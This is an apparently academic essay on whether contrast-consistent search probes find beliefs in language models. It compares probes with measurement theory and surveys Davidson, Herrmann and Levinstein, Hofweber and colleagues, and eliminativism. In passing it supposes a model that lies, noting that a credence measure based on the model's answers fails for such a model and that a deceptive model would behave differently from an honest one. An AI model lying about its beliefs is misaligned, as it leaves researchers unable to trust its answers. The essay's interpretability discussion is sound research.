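All measurement involves assumptions about the thing measured. In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares attributing beliefs to measuring lengths. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive: if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c. Otherwise we couldn't even rank the objects by length. Davidson thinks that we likewise can't attribute any belief to a person except as part of a theory on which they are largely rational. If the comparison extends to truth probes, relying on consistency to find them may be no more of a fault than relying on transitivity to measure length.

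### How axioms become a scale

A representation theorem is a proof that if some comparisons obey certain axioms, numbers can stand for the things compared. For example, if no two sticks in a box are equally long, we can number each stick by how many of the others it is longer than. These numbers put the sticks in order of length.

1. Suppose a is longer than b.
2. By transitivity, a is also longer than every stick that b is longer than.
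3. Since a is longer than b as well, a's number is at least one higher than b's.

Lengths can be measured on a numerical scale only if "longer than" is transitive. If a were longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a, then a's number would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's, which is impossible.

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure beliefs and desires from choices. The difficulty is that a choice depends on both at once, as with Karl and his umbrella. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, explains how Ramsey's method separates them, on the assumption that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. With some invented sums of money, it works like this:

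1. Find an event E such that a woman doesn't care whether she wins $11 if E happens or $11 if it doesn't. She must think the two equally likely.
2. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $11 at 1. If she would swap "$11 if E" for a certain $4 and no less, then $4 has a utility of ½.
3. If she would swap "$4 if E" for a certain $2, then $2 has a utility of ¼.
4. Now offer her $11 if it rains tomorrow. If she values this offer at $2, her credence in rain is 0.25.

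The method works only if her preferences are transitive, stay the same throughout and don't depend on how a gamble is described. But these assumptions don't determine every result. If she is coherent, the offer of $11 if it *doesn't* rain should have a utility of 0.75, but nothing in the four steps guarantees that she will value it that way. She might swap it for $4, and then her credences in rain and no rain would add up to only 0.75.

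### Conditions that can fail

Davidson's example shows how a condition of measurement can also be open to test. Transitivity alone doesn't tell us how to find out which of two sticks is longer. We also need an empirical test, such as laying them side by side to see which extends further. Together, transitivity and the test predict that we will never find three sticks where the first extends past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first.

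This prediction is bold. Ten sticks allow 45 comparisons, which could come out in about 35 trillion ways, and only about 3.6 million of those contain no circle. Random results would form a consistent ranking about one time in ten million. So when the sticks do form a ranking, we have learned something about them, even though we couldn't have measured them if they hadn't.

Suppose we did find a circle. We could give up transitivity, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could blame the test, but then it would be unclear what we had meant by "longer". Or we could conclude that the sticks aren't rigid. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we must pick one of these answers, because the axioms and tests support each other and together help to define what a rigid physical object is. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, defends the comparison and argues that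 if transitivity failed for weight, the scale would not apply and we would no longer be measuring weight.

Davidson was less willing to let the assumption of consistency fail for preferences. In the 1950s he ran experiments on decision making with the philosopher Patrick Suppes, and according to Lee they treated transitivity as a simplification that people's choices might refute. In a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, people's choices were intransitive at first but became steadily more consistent without any reward or feedback, and were almost perfectly consistent after six sessions. If Davidson took the option a person chose most often as their real preference, hardly any inconsistencies remained. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this and gave up experimental psychology. He came to think the experiment showed how easily we can interpret choices as consistent, and that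 nobody can clearly say what should convince us that someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time.

Davidson argued that a man's choice of an apple over a pear doesn't settle what he prefers, because he may be choosing what is red or what is on his left. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) replies that this is a standard problem of experimental design, which physicists also face when they have to rule out other causes of a particle's motion. He adds that it is hard to think of anything researchers have investigated more thoroughly than transitivity.

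The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later found the kind of failure that Davidson had considered so difficult to describe. As Lee explains, Davidson and Suppes's method couldn't register a reversal of preference, because it would have classified someone who chose differently between the same two gambles on different occasions as indifferent between them. Kahneman and Tversky instead assumed that people believed the probabilities stated in the problem, so they didn't need Ramsey's method. They found that describing the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains systematically reverses people's preferences. Related work comparing what people demand to give up an object with what they would pay for it found intransitive preferences.

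Psychologists concluded that the theory was wrong about these people, not that they had no preferences. The theory may be wrong even about ideally rational people, since Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. The episode counts against treating any single axiom as a condition of having attitudes at all. It also shows how such an assumption can hide an inconsistency. Classifying a reversal as indifference does this, much as contrast-consistent search (CCS) does when it averages the two scores for a pair.

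### Where a probe differs from a ruler

When we measure sticks, we choose the test first and then find out whether its results form an order. In CCS, the researcher uses the desired pattern to choose the test, since training searches a space with thousands of dimensions for a direction that gives paired texts opposite scores.

Someone who doesn't know how to compare the lengths of ten sticks could try thousands of ways of comparing them and keep one that gives a transitive ranking. That ranking might be by weight, age or price rather than length. As Davidson points out, if transitivity were all there was to "longer than", the phrase would mean the same as "warmer than" or "later than". Negation consistency has the same limitation, which is why a CCS probe can satisfy it by detecting sentiment or a random word.

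The woman with the sticks learns that some comparison puts them in order. We may not learn even that much about a model from a good fit to a small set of training pairs, because some direction would fit the pairs whatever the model represented.

CCS therefore has an axiom but no procedure comparable to laying the sticks side by side. Researchers can supply one by checking the probe against statements whose truth they know, or by changing the activations to see whether the model's answers change. They can also run the kind of coherence test described earlier, which a probe can fail. The comparison with length supports using these tests, but it doesn't make the probe's consistency on its training pairs a measurement of anything.

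### Can anyone do without the assumption?

An interpretivist can admit that CCS assumes some rationality and reply that every other method does too. If a researcher asks a model whether cats are mammals and takes "yes" to be its belief, she assumes that it uses those words as English speakers do and won't go on to deny that cats are mammals. If she trains a probe on labeled statements instead, she assumes that the model is mostly right about them, which is a form of Davidson's principle of charity. To say that the model is mistaken about bats, she must credit it with enough sensible beliefs about bats for the mistake to be about them. Davidson says that crediting people with a good deal of consistency is unavoidable rather than "mere charity".

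This is a good answer to anyone who wants a measure of belief with no assumptions, but it is a weaker defense of CCS, because Davidson's interpreter uses the assumption differently. The interpreter applies it to the whole pattern of someone's beliefs, desires and actions, and must be ready to revise any part of the theory as evidence comes in. If a speaker seems to assert and deny the same thing, the interpreter may decide that a word is ambiguous, that the speaker is joking, or that he is confused about this one subject. CCS applies the requirement to each pair separately, and its only response to a conflict is to adjust the probe. It also uses no evidence about what the model does. An interpretivist should therefore accept the assumption of rationality but object to how CCS applies it.

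Lee proposes a more modest use of the assumption, modeled on Galileo's idealizations. A physicist who studies motion on a frictionless plane doesn't believe that such planes exist. The sociologist Max Weber recommended studying a stock exchange panic in the same way, by working out what investors would have done if they had acted rationally and attributing any departure from that to the panic. On this approach, rationality is a convenient starting assumption that can be revised in light of the evidence, not part of what it is to have beliefs.

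For probes, this means using consistency to find a direction and then treating inconsistencies on new statements as information about the model or the probe. This seems to be the best defense of CCS, partly because it doesn't depend on whether Davidson is right about the nature of belief. But it works only if researchers look at the two scores before averaging them and report how often they conflict.

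### Coherence as one standard among four

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can apply Ramsey's method to language models. It is unclear whether the models have preferences, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein described the models' behavior as little more than assigning probabilities to tokens. Models that carry out long tasks as agents now provide more behavior to interpret, but it is still hard to say which of their choices express preferences. But researchers can see and change any activation, then run the model again from the same starting state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and judge it by four standards, which it can meet to varying degrees.

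The first requirement is accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, since someone could train a model on falsehoods and it might then reasonably believe them. They rejected this because nobody knows which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet.

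Their coherence standard is broader than negation consistency. The measured beliefs should roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, and the measure should also work for combinations of statements. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because otherwise we wouldn't know what to say the model believed.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every subject. A model might represent truth along one direction for cities and along the opposite direction for plants. It would still track truth in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they learned about cities to find out what it believed about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical and expect what satisfies it to change as methods improve.

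The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. In their example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. A general test is harder, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its other beliefs and any goals it has. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would behave quite differently.

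Herrmann and Levinstein see coherence as useful because researchers can check it without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. They criticize CCS for relying almost entirely on coherence, since many properties other than belief are coherent. A probe trained for consistency can therefore still qualify as a measure of belief, but it has to do so through accuracy, uniformity, use and kinds of coherence that its training didn't impose.

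This answer to the charge is sensible, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to weigh the standards against each other. That leaves open cases such as a representation that is highly accurate but that the model hardly uses. They also ask only when it is useful to describe a representation as belief-like, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks there is a further fact about whether the model believes something.

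### Representation without coherence

Other philosophers think that what a state represents depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it. On this view, a researcher may not need coherence at all. In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a linguistic property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a model will probably predict "are" after the word "People". If a researcher edits the activations that seem to represent "People" as plural so that they represent it as singular, the model should predict "is" instead. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Harding's list has no counterpart to their own standards of coherence and uniformity.

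Harding's criteria are disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making representation relative to a particular task, arguing that this makes each finding less general and so less explanatory. It also drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But neither Harding nor this paper adds a coherence requirement.

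Probes can show that a model's activations carry information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites probes that recovered the state of an Othello board from a model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. Carrying information differs from believing, because in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of the term, a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining, whereas a person can believe that it is raining when it isn't.

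In a survey of theories of mental content, Chalmers concludes that neither information nor use fully explains content. Theories based on information work well for perception, where a neuron that fires in response to edges plausibly represents edges, but less well for addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often fail to determine a single content. Many theories therefore combine the two, and so do some experiments. When researchers changed the Othello model's activations so that a probe classified a black piece as white, the model made moves that fit a board where that piece was white.

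If a state in a model carries information about whether cats are mammals, and the model uses it to answer questions about cats, then on these views the state represents that cats are mammals, even if the model mishandles "Cats are not mammals". The negation requirement in CCS can then help researchers search for representations, even though consistency isn't what makes a state a representation. The search will also pick up states that aren't representations, but it may still be a good way to look. The charge that CCS assumes rationality therefore matters much less, because consistency wasn't supposed to show that the state was a representation. But CCS doesn't show whether the model uses the state, and a researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out.

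Calling the state a belief brings back a limited requirement of rationality. Chalmers thinks that having beliefs and desires plausibly consists partly in acting in ways that would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. This requirement relates beliefs to desires and actions, not a statement to its negation. Researchers can avoid it by speaking, as Chalmers suggests, of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. Generalized attitudes could be enough for a researcher who only wants to know what a model represents.

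### A fact about truth

An atomist, who denies that a belief's content depends on its relations to other beliefs, has a simpler reply to the charge. "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" have opposite truth values whatever anybody believes. Two unconnected alarms from different manufacturers can illustrate the point, if one is meant to ring when a room is above 20 degrees and the other when it isn't. If each is right 95% of the time, both are right at least 90% of the time, so exactly one rings at least 90% of the time. Their consistency comes from their reliability and the facts about temperature. Researchers looking for states that track truth can likewise expect those states to be consistent without assuming holism.

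The reply works best for statements the model gets right. Suppose the model wrongly represents "Bats are birds" as true. The nature of truth doesn't determine how it will represent "Bats are not birds", yet CCS still rewards opposite scores for the pair. Anyone who expects opposite scores is assuming that a model that is wrong about one statement will also be wrong about the other, which is an assumption about the model.

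An atomist could defend, as an empirical generalization, the assumption that a model that accepts a falsehood also rejects its negation. Perhaps the text that taught the model that bats are birds also taught it to reject the claim that they aren't. Or the atomist could drop the assumption and accept that CCS may miss mistakes that don't come in matching pairs. Both options are compatible with atomism. But one reason for training probes without labels was to find out what a model represents when it disagrees with human labelers, and in those cases the logic of truth alone doesn't justify CCS's consistency constraint.

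### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

The positions so far presuppose that coherence is an appropriate standard for a language model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether the standard applies depends on how developers trained the model. They distinguish an irrational person, who fails to meet the norms of rationality, from a toaster, which is "arational" because those norms don't apply to it.

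Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness. If someone falsely believes he is head chef at a French restaurant, his belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. They grant that a language model's internal states may represent the world. But they argue that if the model is trained only to predict text, its states are correct when they improve its predictions. By that standard, a simplified and false model of the world would be the correct one to have if it predicted the text better. They conclude that the states lack the standard of truth that belief requires.

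When human raters reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the further function of being true and can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or selecting its training text for truth, could have the same effect. They admit that human raters can reward only answers they believe are true, and leave open how direct the connection to truth has to be.

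The norms of coherence follow from this aim. Text on the internet contradicts itself, so a model whose only task is to reproduce the patterns in that text has no reason to be consistent. A model that aims at truth does, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. To measure inaccuracy, take the difference between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, then square the differences and add them up. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation, and compare this with 0.6 and 0.4:

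| Credences | Inaccuracy if the statement is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the facts turn out. So anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of credence that doesn't assume coherence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the probability it gives to all forms of assent by the total for assent and dissent. If it gives 0.6 to "yes" and similar answers, 0.2 to "no" and similar answers, and 0.2 to everything else, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They ask separately about not-p, and the two credences may not sum to one. They accept the norm that CCS uses, that a rational model's credences would sum to one, but they don't think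 it should be part of the definition of credence.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't work for a model that lies, because the measure depends on what the model is disposed to answer. They think it is unclear whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces, as Burns and colleagues wanted CCS to do.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a CCS probe could find a perfectly consistent truth direction in GPT-J without finding any beliefs, because GPT-J, one of the models in the 2022 experiments, had learned only to predict text. Even in a model trained for truthfulness, inconsistency would be hard to interpret, because it might come from a failure of rationality or from successfully learning inconsistent text. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text was. Hofweber and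 colleagues report a related experiment with partly artificial text, in which a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was. When the researchers updated the model, however, its beliefs did not change as an ideal reasoner's would.

A model's training objective may not determine the standard of correctness for its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution raises a problem for the view that it does, because evolution favored true beliefs at most as a means to reproduction. If states that track truth only as a means to something else can't have truth as their standard, human beliefs would seem to lack that standard too. If they can, a model that tracks truth in order to predict text might also have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that human perception has the function of being accurate, but they would then need to explain why a representation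 inside a text predictor can't acquire the same function.

### What if there are no beliefs?

Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs, at least as ordinary psychology conceives them. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that eliminativism would follow if certain neural networks turned out to be good models of human memory. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind and explains its central idea, propositional modularity. According to Ramsey and colleagues, ordinary psychology takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that play a causal role.

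Suppose a man believes that a shop sells bread and that it sells milk. We ordinarily think that he could forget about the milk and still remember the bread, and that if he goes there for bread, only one of these beliefs need have caused the trip. In the kind of network that Ramsey and colleagues discussed, we can't easily identify a separate part for each proposition, because the network stores what it has learned across the same set of connections. They argued that if human memory works like that, nothing in it matches the ordinary idea of a belief.

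Language models are also neural networks, so a truth direction in one could provide some of the evidence needed to vindicate belief. If the direction separates true statements from false ones, the states along it are semantically interpretable. If changing those states changes the model's answers, they play a causal role. Neither result establishes that the states are discrete in the relevant sense. Stich later described the argument as being about belief or "propositional memory", which concerns what a network stores. As Chalmers explains, a network's lasting beliefs would be in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while its activations contain at most its current judgments. A probe examines activations, so it can detect a judgment about cats without showing how the model stores information about them.

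Experiments on editing weights bear more directly on storage. Chalmers describes one in which researchers found the layer of a language model that contributed most to its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and adjusted that layer until the model answered "Rome". The edit changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if a single belief guided both answers, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

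A probe's consistency on its training pairs does not count against eliminativism, since a direction for "Banana" can be consistent too. Eliminativists would find it harder to dismiss success on relations not used in training, together with evidence that the model uses the representation. Even then, they could say that researchers had discovered a replacement for belief. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude categories that science will refine, but expects some attitudes of this general kind to survive. He also thinks disputes over which states are really beliefs are at least partly verbal.

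If rationality is only a simplifying assumption, incoherent scores are a sign of a bad probe or an incoherent believer. Davidson sometimes has to draw a stronger conclusion, because he holds that insofar as we fail to find a coherent pattern in others' attitudes and actions, we give up the chance of treating them as persons. Making rationality part of belief therefore gives the eliminativist another argument, since sufficiently widespread incoherence would mean that there were no beliefs to find.

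A failed search for a truth direction would not by itself establish that kind of incoherence. To persuade Dennett that a model has no beliefs, for example, an eliminativist would have to show that treating it as a rational agent does not reliably predict what it does.
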